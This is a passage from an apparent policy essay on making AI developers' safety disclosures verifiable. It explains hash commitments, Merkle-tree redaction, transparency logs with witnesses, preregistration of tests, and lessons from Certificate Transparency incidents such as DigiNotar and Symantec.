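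The rule has limits that matter for the comparison with AI. It allows a company to share information privately with someone who agrees to keep it confidential, and it does not cover ordinary business dealings with customers. Because it requires only equal treatment, a company can also comply by disclosing the information to nobody.

One early concern about Regulation FD was that companies would disclose less. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies on average published many more earnings forecasts after the rule, and that analysts' predictions did not become reliably worse. Share prices before an earnings announcement were also closer to the prices after it, which suggests that investors knew more beforehand.

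Small companies fared worse, according to Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007) in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*. Raising money became more expensive for them, especially if they had complex information to convey or lost the analysts who had followed them. Public announcements did not fully replace the private conversations.

These findings are compatible, since an average can hide losses among small firms. But both studies compare periods before and after the rule, which took effect while technology shares were collapsing, so it is hard to separate the rule's effects from those of the crash. Subversion in the two-audience model occurs when a public statement fails because the speaker has a reason to lie, whereas small companies seem to have lost out because fewer people were paying attention and complicated matters were hard to explain in a public announcement.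 A small AI developer with an unusual safety method might face the same difficulty if it could no longer explain the method privately to a regulator or a customer.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers resemble drug companies in the ways that matter under the theory. They address several audiences with different stakes, they choose which results to publish, and outsiders often can't tell which tests they ran. A public register of planned safety tests would therefore help in the same way as a trial register, by making missing results visible.

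But AI has no common trial protocol. Turner's group could combine dozens of antidepressant trials into one effect size because such trials compare a drug with a placebo, use similar measures of depression and name a main outcome in advance. If two AI developers report that 3% of attacks succeeded, they may have used different attacks, allowed different numbers of attempts and defined success differently, so an average of the two figures would mean little. A developer can also change a model without changing its name, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

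AI also lacks a regulator that holds all the raw data. Drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell, so they send it their trial plans before the trials begin and their results, whether good or bad. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, which Turner's group compared with the journals. AI developers' filings with the European AI Office and California don't provide an equivalent record, because the developers write them and decide which test results to include. Nobody can yet calculate how much developers' public accounts overstate safety, because nobody has an independent and complete record to compare them with.

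The trial register would also be difficult to copy in practice, because AI safety tests can be run quickly and privately. A late-stage drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, so it is hard to run one in secret. But an AI developer can run a safety test in an afternoon, see the result, and only then register a "planned" test that it knows the model will pass. It may also run thousands of small tests during development, and a register of all of them would be unreadable. It would make more sense to register only the tests on which a release decision depends, and to have someone outside the company run at least some of them on a model that the developer has not already tested in the same way.

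## What cryptographic commitments, public logs and witnesses can prove

A register of planned safety tests helps only if the developer can't rewrite its plans after seeing the results, yet some plans and results have to stay confidential. With cryptography, a developer can lock in a document's contents without revealing them, reveal part of the document in a way that readers can check, and publish it so that someone will find out if two readers receive different versions. These guarantees are mathematical, so they are firmer than the findings of a document study, but they are much narrower.

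### Committing to a document

Suppose the developer of the invented eight-paragraph report wants to fix the number of successful attacks today and reveal it next month. It picks a long random string, or *salt*, hashes the salt and the text together, and publishes the result:

commitment = H(salt, text)

Next month the developer *opens* the commitment by releasing the text and the salt. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches the commitment.

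A good commitment is both *binding* and *hiding*. It is binding if the developer can't open it to a different text, which would require finding two different pairs of salt and text with the same hash, an infeasible task. It is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the text until the developer opens it.

A hash without a salt is binding but often isn't hiding. Say the developer publishes the hash of the sentence "Testers made 400 attempts, and 12 succeeded." Nobody can run the hash backwards, but a reader who knows the rest of the wording, perhaps from last year's report, can hash the sentence with every possible number of successes from 0 to 400 and see which version matches. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the same warning about a person's age, which an attacker can find by hashing every number from 18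 to 100.

A random 128-bit salt prevents this, because the reader would have to try every salt with every number, about 1.4 × 10⁴¹ combinations. A machine testing a billion billion combinations per second would need more than four million billion years. OpenWallet Foundation Labs adds that the developer must use a fresh salt for each item. If the developer reused one, opening any item would reveal the salt, and readers could then guess the others.

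Salts matter less for long passages, which have too many possible wordings to guess. But without a salt, someone with a leaked draft could still confirm that it was the final text by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

A commitment can also show that a document existed by a certain date, if someone other than the developer recorded when the commitment appeared. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, describe services that receive a hash and sign a statement of the time. They warn that anyone who steals such a service's signing key can backdate documents, so relying on the date means trusting the service.

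### A redacted copy that readers can check

A hash of the whole report is no use to the hospital, which doesn't have the two confidential paragraphs and so can't recompute it. The solution is to hash the paragraphs separately and combine the hashes in a *Merkle tree*:

1. The developer gives each paragraph its own salt and hashes the two together, which produces h₁ to h₈.
2. It hashes these in pairs. For example, h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆). This produces h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
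3. It pairs the results again to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. It hashes those two together to get a single value, the *root*.

The root is a commitment to all eight paragraphs, because changing any paragraph changes its hash, the hashes above it and the root. The developer publishes the root and the number of paragraphs. The regulator then receives the full report, while the public, including the hospital, receives six paragraphs and only the hashes of the other two.

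| | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, with their salts | All eight | 1 to 5 and 8 |
| Bare hashes | None | h₆ and h₇ |
| Hashes to compute | 15 | 13 |
| Result | The root | The same root |

If the fifth paragraph lists 2 successful attacks in the hospital's copy and 12 in the regulator's, the two copies will have different roots. If the developer deletes a paragraph and renumbers the rest, the hospital will have seven pieces for a tree that should have eight. An honest redaction passes the check, and the salts prevent the public from guessing what h₆ and h₇ stand for.

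Engineers already use this method for digital credentials, so that a person can reveal one item, such as their age, without the rest. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), a proposed internet standard for the method, keeps the salted hashes in a plain list instead of a tree. A list would work just as well for eight paragraphs. Trees become worthwhile with thousands or millions of items.

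A credential usually comes from an independent issuer, such as a government, and the holder decides only which parts to show. An AI developer, by contrast, writes the report, signs it and chooses the redactions. A matching root proves that the public copy comes from the same original as the regulator's, but nobody independent vouches for that original.

### What a matching root leaves open

A hidden paragraph can contradict a visible one. The fifth paragraph might report 12 successful attacks, while the confidential seventh says that testers excluded another 36 as unrealistic. The hospital would compute the right root and still believe a figure that the full report undermines. Only the regulator can notice the conflict. The tree helps the regulator act on it by fixing exactly the words the public read and the words the developer withheld.

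The tree also can't be used to check a summary. Suppose the developer sends customers a page saying that "attacks rarely succeeded". None of the eight paragraphs contains that sentence, so the tree has no matching hash. If the developer added the page as a ninth paragraph, customers could check that they all received the same summary, and the regulator could judge whether it was fair.

A developer that hashes its report one paragraph at a time must hide a whole paragraph to protect one phrase, and could use that redaction to hide a bad result in the same paragraph. Hashing by sentence would allow narrower redactions and make broad ones harder to justify.

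The most serious gap is that the developer can build two trees. It can give the regulator a report with 12 successes and the hospital one with 2, each with its own root. Each reader's calculation will match the root they received. To prevent this, everyone has to get the root from the same place.

### Proofs about a public log

That place could be a transparency log, a public record where entries can be added but not removed or altered without detection. Each entry for a safety report might give the developer's name and the report's title, version and root. None of this discloses confidential text.

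The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree of its own. From time to time it signs a *checkpoint*, which states the tree's root, the number of entries and the time. In the design from *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020), a checkpoint is 112 bytes, so readers can easily keep every one they receive. With a checkpoint, they can check two things without downloading the log.

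An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For example, to prove that the fifth paragraph is in the report's tree, the developer supplies the paragraph, its salt and the hashes h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The reader computes h₅, combines it with h₆ to get h₅₆, combines that with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈, and combines that with h₁₂₃₄ to get the root. Doubling the size of the tree adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

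A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a reader saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends three hashes, covering entries 1 to 4, 5 to 6, and 7 to 8. From the first two, the reader computes the old root and compares it with the saved one. From all three, the reader computes the new root and compares it with the one in the new checkpoint. If the operator had altered or removed any of the original six entries, it could not find hashes that pass both checks. A consistency proof for a million entries also takes about 20 hashes.

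*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines both proofs for logs of the certificates that identify websites, but the mathematics also works for other kinds of records. *SCITT Architecture* (2025), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a "content-agnostic" log for signed statements of any type, although its examples all come from software supply chains.

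Even if a log's operator is honest, a developer can log conflicting reports under the same name. It might enter two reports as "version 1.0", one with 12 successes and one with 2, and give different readers inclusion proofs for different entries. Both proofs would be valid. Anyone who read the whole log would see the duplicate, but a hospital has no reason to read thousands of entries about other companies. Mog, a design by Meiklejohn and colleagues, addresses this by keeping a separate history for each name in the log. A reader can request every version filed under one name and check that the list is complete, with much less work than checking the entire log.

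### Split views

The operator can also keep two logs. In the log it shows the regulator, entry 500 is the root of the report with 12 successes. In the log it shows the hospital, entry 500 is the root of the report with 2 successes. As long as the operator only adds entries to each log and never alters old ones, every inclusion proof and consistency proof is valid within the log that the reader sees. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that an operator can always do this if readers deal only with the operator. A developer that runs its own log can do it alone. If someone else runs the log, the developer would need the operator to collude or would have to steal the operator's signing key.

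Researchers studied this problem before transparency logs existed. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, designed a file server that its users don't have to trust. In the simplest version, a user who reads or changes a file signs the complete history of operations up to that point. Suppose Alice changes a file, and the server hides the change from Bob when he reads the file. Alice has signed a history that contains her change, Bob has signed one that doesn't, and neither history is a continuation of the other.

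Each user's software accepts a history only if it includes that user's own last operation. If the server hides Bob's last operation from Alice, it can't show Bob anything she does afterwards, because her signature covers a history without that operation. It can't show Alice anything that Bob does either. Under this guarantee, which Li and colleagues call *fork consistency*, a dishonest server can divide its users into groups with different histories, but it can never merge the groups again without the users noticing.

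The same applies to a log if its readers save their latest checkpoint and require a consistency proof for each new one. Once the hospital has saved a checkpoint from the false log, the operator can't switch the hospital to the regulator's log, because no valid proof connects the two. Even a brief lie leaves the operator permanently at risk of being caught, since the regulator and the hospital might compare checkpoints at any time.

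Li and colleagues write that no system can offer a stronger guarantee than this without a trusted online party. If Alice comes online, changes a file and leaves, Bob can't know that the server is hiding her change unless he learns from another source that she was online.

Readers can most simply detect a split by comparing checkpoints. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) considers what they can then prove. If two checkpoints have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator has signed two contradictory statements, and anyone who sees them can verify this. If the numbers differ, the readers must ask the operator for a consistency proof. An operator that has split the log can't produce one, but it can simply not reply, and the readers can't tell this from a server failure. Other readers would have to ask too before they could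 be confident that something was wrong.

Few people compare checkpoints in practice. Meiklejohn and colleagues quoted a finding that systems for doing so had "next to no deployment in the wild". They thought this was probably because existing proposals relied on major changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication between many participants, or blockchains. Comparison may be easier for safety reports, since there are far fewer of them than websites, and a regulator and a hospital could compare checkpoints by email. A hospital whose contract forbids sharing the report might still be free to share the root, which reveals nothing about the text.

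### How many witnesses are enough

Readers don't have to contact one another if independent organisations, called *witnesses*, check the log for them. Each witness keeps the latest checkpoint it has accepted. When the operator sends a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new checkpoint doesn't conflict with the one it kept. If the proof fails, the witness keeps the evidence. Readers accept a checkpoint only when enough witnesses have signed it.

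As a contributor to the mailing list of the logging project Sigsum explained in 2022, a single witness's signature shows that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, but a split view may still exist. The operator could show the true log to one witness and a false log to another, then give each reader the signature for the version it wants that reader to believe.

The number of signatures that readers need depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Let there be n witnesses, and let readers require k signatures. An operator with two conflicting histories needs k signatures on each, so 2k in total. Only n witnesses exist, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. Honest witnesses never do that. If at most f witnesses are dishonest, a split view is therefore impossible when

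2k − n > f

If a log has ten witnesses, three of them dishonest, and readers require seven signatures, two conflicting histories would need to share at least 2 × 7 − 10 = 4 signers. Only the three dishonest witnesses would sign both, so an attempt to show different readers different histories fails. If readers require six signatures, the histories need to share only two signers, and the attack can succeed. The three dishonest witnesses sign both histories, three honest witnesses see and sign only the true one, and three other honest witnesses see and sign only the false one. Each history then has six signatures without the remaining honest witness.

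Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same condition in a more general form. A higher threshold is harder to meet because witnesses can be offline or refuse to sign. The table shows the trade-off for ten witnesses.

| Signatures required | Signers that two histories must share | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
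| 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

If readers require all ten signatures, one honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, but one witness with a broken server can stop the log. For a log with n witnesses to keep running when all f dishonest ones refuse to sign, the honest ones must supply all k required signatures, so k can be at most n − f. Combining this with the condition for preventing split views gives n > 3f. A log therefore needs at least ten witnesses to prevent split views and keep running with three dishonest ones, and even then all seven honest witnesses have to respond. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider that unrealistic. Waiting for signatures is a bigger problem for a web browser, which needs an answer within a second, than for a hospital that can wait until tomorrow to read a safety report, so a log of safety reports could set a high threshold.

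Computing power doesn't limit the number of witnesses. Syta and colleagues built a system that collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into one short signature. They calculate that with more than 3,000 witnesses, up to 1,000 could collude without being able to split the log.

Finding independent witnesses is harder. The formula counts organisations that would have to be corrupted separately, so ten witnesses that depend on the developer for money may provide no more protection than one. Plausible candidates include universities, regulators, customers' associations and rival developers, who would have a motive to catch each other. None of them would need to see confidential text, because they would handle only roots.

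Readers must also rely on the same witnesses, as the proof of security assumes. If the hospital trusted one group of ten witnesses and the regulator trusted another ten with no members in common, the operator could show each group a different log. The specification *tlog cosignature* sets out a standard format for witnesses' signatures, but someone must still decide which witnesses to trust.

Witnesses can do more than check that a log has only grown. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses for software updates could ensure that each version number has only one program file. Witnesses for safety reports could likewise refuse to sign if a developer entered two reports under the same title and version, which would stop the trick with duplicate entries. They could not judge whether a report was true. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues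 (2025) similarly propose logging a signed hash of the files of each AI model that people download, so that users can be sure of getting the same version as everyone else, but note that this reveals nothing about what the model does.

### Anchoring a log in Bitcoin

A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, can also replace the witnesses. *Catena*, by Tomescu and Devadas, relies on Bitcoin's rule against spending the same coin twice. The log's operator places each statement in a Bitcoin transaction that spends the output of the transaction holding the previous statement. Since Bitcoin allows only one transaction to spend a given output, each statement can have only one successor. To equivocate, meaning to show two readers different histories, the operator would have to spend an output twice. *Permissionless Blockchains and Secure Logging* (2019) therefore rates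 Catena's resistance to equivocation as equal to Bitcoin's.

The operator can add one statement about every ten minutes, and readers should wait an hour before relying on it. Neither these delays nor the cost, which varies, would matter much for safety reports. Tomescu and Devadas estimated 7 to 12 US cents per statement in their paper, while their 2018 lecture gave fees of $16.24 for one day in December 2017. The operator can also combine many statements in a Merkle tree and pay once.

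Catena's readers don't need to trust a list of named witnesses, but they must trust that no attacker controls most of Bitcoin's computing power. They also need the correct starting transaction for each log, because a developer that gave two readers different ones could maintain a separate log for each without spending anything twice. A blockchain is no better than witnesses for establishing whether an entry is true. One slide in the lecture describes a statement in such a log as one that "might be false, but everybody sees it".

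### Twenty tests and one published result

A log can't make a developer open its commitments. Suppose the developer runs the 400-attempt attack test twenty times, logs a separate salted commitment to each result, and opens only the one with the fewest successful attacks. The published result is genuine and unaltered, and it has an inclusion proof. Readers can't tell that nineteen other hashes in the log are commitments to equal or worse results from the same test.

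A developer that chooses which runs to reveal can report a misleadingly low success rate through luck alone. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, a run of 400 attempts will have 12 successes on average, and only about 4% of runs will have 6 or fewer. But the chance that at least one of twenty runs will have 6 or fewer is about 59%, so a developer that opens only the best of twenty can typically claim a success rate of about 1.5%, half the true rate. Each commitment is binding, but it doesn't reveal how many other runs the developer committed to.

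The remedy is a public list of test plans. Before each test, the developer enters a plan under the next number in sequence. The plan names the exact model snapshot, the main measure and the deadline for entering the result.

| Plan | Snapshot | Main measure | Result due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | A | Successes in 400 attempts, attack set 1 | 1 April | 12 of 400 |
| 42 | A | Successes in 400 attempts, attack set 2 | 1 April | Confidential, commitment entered |
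| 43 | A | Successes in 400 attempts, attack set 3 | 8 April | Overdue |

The numbers prevent the developer from dropping plan 43, and the deadline prevents it from leaving the test pending forever. If the developer reports nothing by then, readers know that it planned a test and missed its own deadline. They can't be sure whether it ran the test, so a developer that cancels one should have to enter the reason.

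If a plan describes a dangerous attack method, the developer can also keep it confidential by entering a salted hash of it and leaving only the number, the snapshot and the deadline readable. Anyone who later receives the plan, such as a regulator, can check that the developer measured what it said it would. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting AI tests, mentions "hashes of non-public preregistration" as one way to support transparency when a full release isn't possible. It also includes questions about which audiences received the results at each stage, and whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model without reporting it. These are the right questions, but a template relies on the developer to answer honestly, whereas a numbered list makes some omissions visible.

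Even a numbered list can't reveal tests that the developer never registered, so a developer could still run twenty tests in private, then register and repeat the one with the most favourable result. If that result was luck, the new run will probably produce about 12 successes again, provided the testers make new attempts rather than replaying the old ones. If the twenty tests used different sets of attacks and the developer chose the weakest set, the advantage will remain. Registration therefore removes most of the benefit of repeating the same test until it goes well, but little of the benefit of choosing an easy test.

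*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a stricter rule for AI services that pass users' data to others. The system must log a declaration before each transfer, and if logging fails, it must not send the data. Test software could likewise refuse to start until the log had accepted a plan. This would cover every test the developer ran with that software, but not tests it ran with other software. Proving that a result came from the snapshot named in the plan would still require separate evidence about the computation.

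### What readers have to do

Every guarantee so far depends on readers knowing which log to check. A developer could direct the regulator to one log and the hospital to another, each with its own honest operator and witnesses, and neither log would contain a split view. To prevent this, an authority that both readers already trust, such as the regulator, would have to publish the log's name, its operator's key and the list of witnesses.

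Readers also have to check the reports they receive against the log. If 1 customer in 100 does so, a developer that lies to a single customer has a 99% chance of going undetected. If it tells the same lie to 100 customers, the chance that none of them checks falls to 37%, and with 500 customers it is below 1%. Logs are therefore much better for catching a lie told to many customers than a lie told to one. Software that checks every report automatically would protect the single customer too, because nobody would have to remember to check.

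Finally, the developer must have entered the statement in the log. If a salesperson tells the hospital by phone that nobody has ever broken through the safeguards, the hospital has no log entry to compare with the claim. Laurie and colleagues hoped that browsers would eventually refuse any website certificate missing from the logs, which would effectively force issuers to log them all. A hospital could similarly state in its contract that it will rely only on safety claims that come with an inclusion proof. Its staff would then have to disregard the salesperson's claim.

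## How public logs have worked on the internet

A website's certificate is a signed file that tells a browser which cryptographic key belongs to the site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and any authority that browsers trust can issue one for any website, so a single careless or compromised authority can let an attacker impersonate a bank or an email service. Certificate Transparency (CT) makes authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs, and browsers now refuse certificates that come without evidence of logging. CT's history shows what happens to public logs when ordinary companies run them under pressure.

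### The DigiNotar break-in

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August somebody posted online a false certificate for Google's websites that DigiNotar had not revoked. Attackers had already used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

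The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar generally kept its activity records on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had tampered with the records. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, DigiNotar also failed to tell its customers or the authorities promptly about the intrusion. The company went bankrupt.

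The attack led to the creation of CT. If browsers had accepted only logged certificates, the attacker would have had to publish the false Google certificate where Google could see it.

### What browsers demand

Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends the contents to one or more public logs. Each log's operator returns a receipt, a signed promise to add the certificate to the log soon. The authority normally puts the receipts inside the certificate, so the website's owner has nothing extra to do. The browser checks the receipts when somebody visits the site.

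Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate to have receipts from two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days. At least two different operators must have signed the receipts. An unlogged certificate doesn't work in Chrome, but Google does not treat issuing one as misconduct. Firefox introduced a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and later on Android.

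A copy of Chrome deliberately stops checking for receipts if it has not received an updated list of approved logs for 70 days. Otherwise, an old browser might reject good certificates because its list lacks the newer logs.

Certificate authorities had little reason to log certificates at first. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) points out that logging created work for an authority without making its customers safer, because an attacker could seek a false certificate from another authority. Google had leverage because so many people used Chrome, but if it had refused unlogged certificates before enough authorities were logging theirs, much of the web would have stopped working and people would have changed browsers. Google began requiring logging in January 2015 for extended-validation certificates, a premium type, and later widened the rule to all publicly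 trusted certificates.

### Symantec's incomplete account

The logs exposed a problem within nine months. On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version of a certificate that an authority sends to a log. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google had discovered the pre-certificate through the logs.

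After an investigation, Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without the owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Its first disclosure had covered less than 1% of the total. Most of the certificates it missed were for unregistered domains, which had no owner to impersonate, but it had also missed most of those for registered domains.

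Google could challenge Symantec's account because it had a record that Symantec did not control. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and asked for a public explanation and an outside audit.

In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla discussion forum drew attention to more questionable certificates. An investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that in April 2018 Chrome would stop trusting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when full logging began, and that in October 2018 it would reject nearly all the others. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

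Three years passed between the google.com discovery and the final step, partly because websites needed time to replace their certificates. The logs showed which certificates Symantec had issued but not why, so it took an investigation to uncover the lack of oversight. Browser makers then had to impose a consequence.

### Entries that nobody read

Publishing a certificate helps only if somebody recognises it as wrong. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders and found no evidence of misuse, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

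Cloudflare runs CT logs itself, and its business depends on customers trusting its security expertise, yet for up to eighteen months it missed log entries for rogue certificates that Fina had issued for its DNS service. "We failed three times," it admitted, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it hadn't set up adequate filtering for alerts. The certificates threatened only some users, because Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default but Chrome and Firefox did not.

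### How logs fail

Log operators make mistakes too. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Browser makers stopped relying on the affected log after 16 of these failures, which Ayer calls fatal.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Operator issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| Operator added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
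| Log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
| Signed checkpoint was inconsistent | 4 | 4 |
| Operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody compromised the signing key | 1 | 1 |
| All | 23 | 16 |

Ayer attributes one failure to a security breach and none to deliberate cheating, although the causes of four are unknown. Most of the failures resulted from ordinary problems with software and storage. Even some of the inconsistent checkpoints, the kind of evidence that would expose a split view, came from administrative mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused a live log's signing key for a test log, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to the live log's database. Proof that an operator signed two conflicting histories therefore doesn't establish that it meant to deceive anyone.

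The mathematics can also make a trivial error permanent. In June 2021 a single bit changed in the stored hash of entry 65,562,066 in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. DigiCert signed a checkpoint that included the wrong hash, and Ayer's monitoring service noticed that the log's entries no longer produced the signed root. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) explains that DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have had to either find an entry that matched the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or sign a second checkpoint that contradicted the first. Chrome retired the log.

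In September 2022 DigiCert lost the database behind some of its Yeti logs. Rowley (2022) wrote in *Yeti CT log database issue*, "It's totally dead, and I don't think we can recover it." In March 2025 an overloaded database apparently lost entries from the company's Nessie 2025 log, and Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, recommended retiring the log. Chrome retired Yeti 2025 that July, again because of errors that DigiCert could not repair.

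When a log fails, websites normally keep working, because each certificate carries receipts from several logs. Chrome still accepts a receipt that a log issued before it was retired, as long as at least one of the certificate's other receipts comes from a log that is still approved. A developer could protect a safety report in the same way by entering it in two or three logs. Somebody would also have to keep the report itself, since a lost document can't be recovered from its hash.

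Ayer recommends that operators issue the receipt only after storing a signed checkpoint that includes the certificate. He estimates that this and two other changes, simpler storage and software that tolerates configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A log of safety reports could easily adopt the rule, because a developer can wait for its report to enter the log, while websites expect a certificate within seconds. The log would also hold far fewer entries than the tens of millions in Yeti 2022.

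### Why browsers don't compare checkpoints

A receipt is weaker than an inclusion proof because it shows only that an operator promised to log the certificate. A dishonest authority working with two dishonest operators could issue a certificate that browsers accept and nobody else sees. A browser could prevent this by asking the log for an inclusion proof, but the request would reveal to the log's operator which website the browser's user was visiting.

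The designers of CT also expected browsers to guard against split views by comparing checkpoints, a practice known as gossip, but left the details for a later document. *Gossiping in CT*, by Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, described three ways to do it, but the draft expired. According to Educated Guesswork, no browser was known to have implemented gossip. Browsers have no natural way to find and contact one another, and checking whether two checkpoints are consistent can require another request to the log.

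Google replaced gossip with central checks. It continually queries approved logs to test whether each log shows everyone the same history. Chrome also checks a sample of the receipts that its users encounter. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes the first version, in which the browser sent a random sample of receipts from users who had agreed to share security data, and Google's servers checked whether the logs contained the entries that the receipts promised. Chrome later extended the checks to users with default security settings, using a lookup designed to reveal less about which sites they visit.

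Sampling would very probably catch a false certificate used against 300,000 people, as happened in Iran, but could miss one used against a single journalist. Stark and Thompson acknowledge that attackers could also avoid users who send reports, or block the reports while the victim remains on a network the attackers control. The audit detects an unlogged certificate only after Chrome has accepted it, so it can't protect the first victim.

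Firefox does less checking than Chrome. Keeler, a Mozilla engineer, wrote that the browser treats receipts as countersignatures and does not handle the tree. Firefox also takes its list of approved logs from Google. The web's logs therefore depend heavily on Google, which sets Chrome's rules, runs some of the logs and audits the others. Google also develops frontier AI models, so a log of safety reports organised in this way would put one developer in charge of checking its rivals and itself.

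### Messaging keys, software packages and Apple's servers

End-to-end encrypted messaging creates a similar problem. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone usually gets Bob's encryption key from the company that runs the service. If the company supplies a false key, it can read the message. Under CONIKS, a research design from 2015, the company regularly publishes a signed root for its whole directory of keys. Bob's app checks that the directory lists his real key, and other parties check that everyone sees the same root.

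WhatsApp and Apple have since built logs of this type. WhatsApp can check a contact's key against the log when a user opens the encryption details for a conversation. Apple's iMessage checks keys in the background for people who turn on its verification feature, and warns them if something doesn't match. Educated Guesswork notes that Apple's system does use gossip, which is easier there because the apps already send messages to each other.

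The programming language Go has a public log of software package hashes called the checksum database. When a programmer downloads a package version that is new to a project, Go's standard tool normally compares the package's hash with the one in the log. If the hashes differ, the tool reports a security error and stops. This prevents someone from quietly giving one programmer a version 1.4 that differs from everyone else's, as Meta's two texts labelled version 1.1 differed from each other. A matching hash doesn't show that the package is safe.

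Apple uses a log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own processor. The log holds a fingerprint of each software image that the servers run, and a phone sends a request only to servers whose hardware attests to running a logged image.

| What is logged | Who checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | The browser | It shows an error instead of the page |
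| iMessage keys | The phone, if its owner has turned the feature on | It warns the owner |
| WhatsApp keys | The app, when the user opens the encryption details | It does not confirm the key |
| Go packages | Go's download tool | It stops |
| Private Cloud Compute software | The phone | It does not send the request |

Software does the checking in all of these systems, so users don't need to understand hashes. The messaging systems mostly inform people, while the browser, Go and Private Cloud Compute prevent the risky action.

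### Signing AI models

Sigstore, a project prompted by the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, provides a log for open-source software. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it in 2025 for downloadable AI models. The publisher proves its identity by logging in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. It then signs a hash of the model's files with a temporary key, so it never has to store a long-term key that somebody might steal. The publisher enters the signature in Sigstore's public log, Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof that the publisher can distribute with the model.

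Hashing and signing a model's files adds little work. Llama 3.1 405B, whose files take up about 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes on a powerful machine, and all but 0.6 seconds of that was hashing. Smaller models with files of up to 48 gigabytes took between one and three seconds. Checking a signature adds about six milliseconds to the time needed to hash the files.

Publishers may still choose not to sign their models. Hugging Face, the largest collection of downloadable models, already offered an older form of signing, in which publishers manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found it on fewer than 2% of models. Few publishers used the optional signatures in the main Python package collection either, and nobody could verify many of those signatures. The collection dropped support for them in 2023. Maven Central, a collection of Java packages, requires signatures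 before it will publish anything. Publishers may adopt the Sigstore method more readily because they don't have to manage keys, but these examples suggest that requiring signatures matters more than making them convenient.

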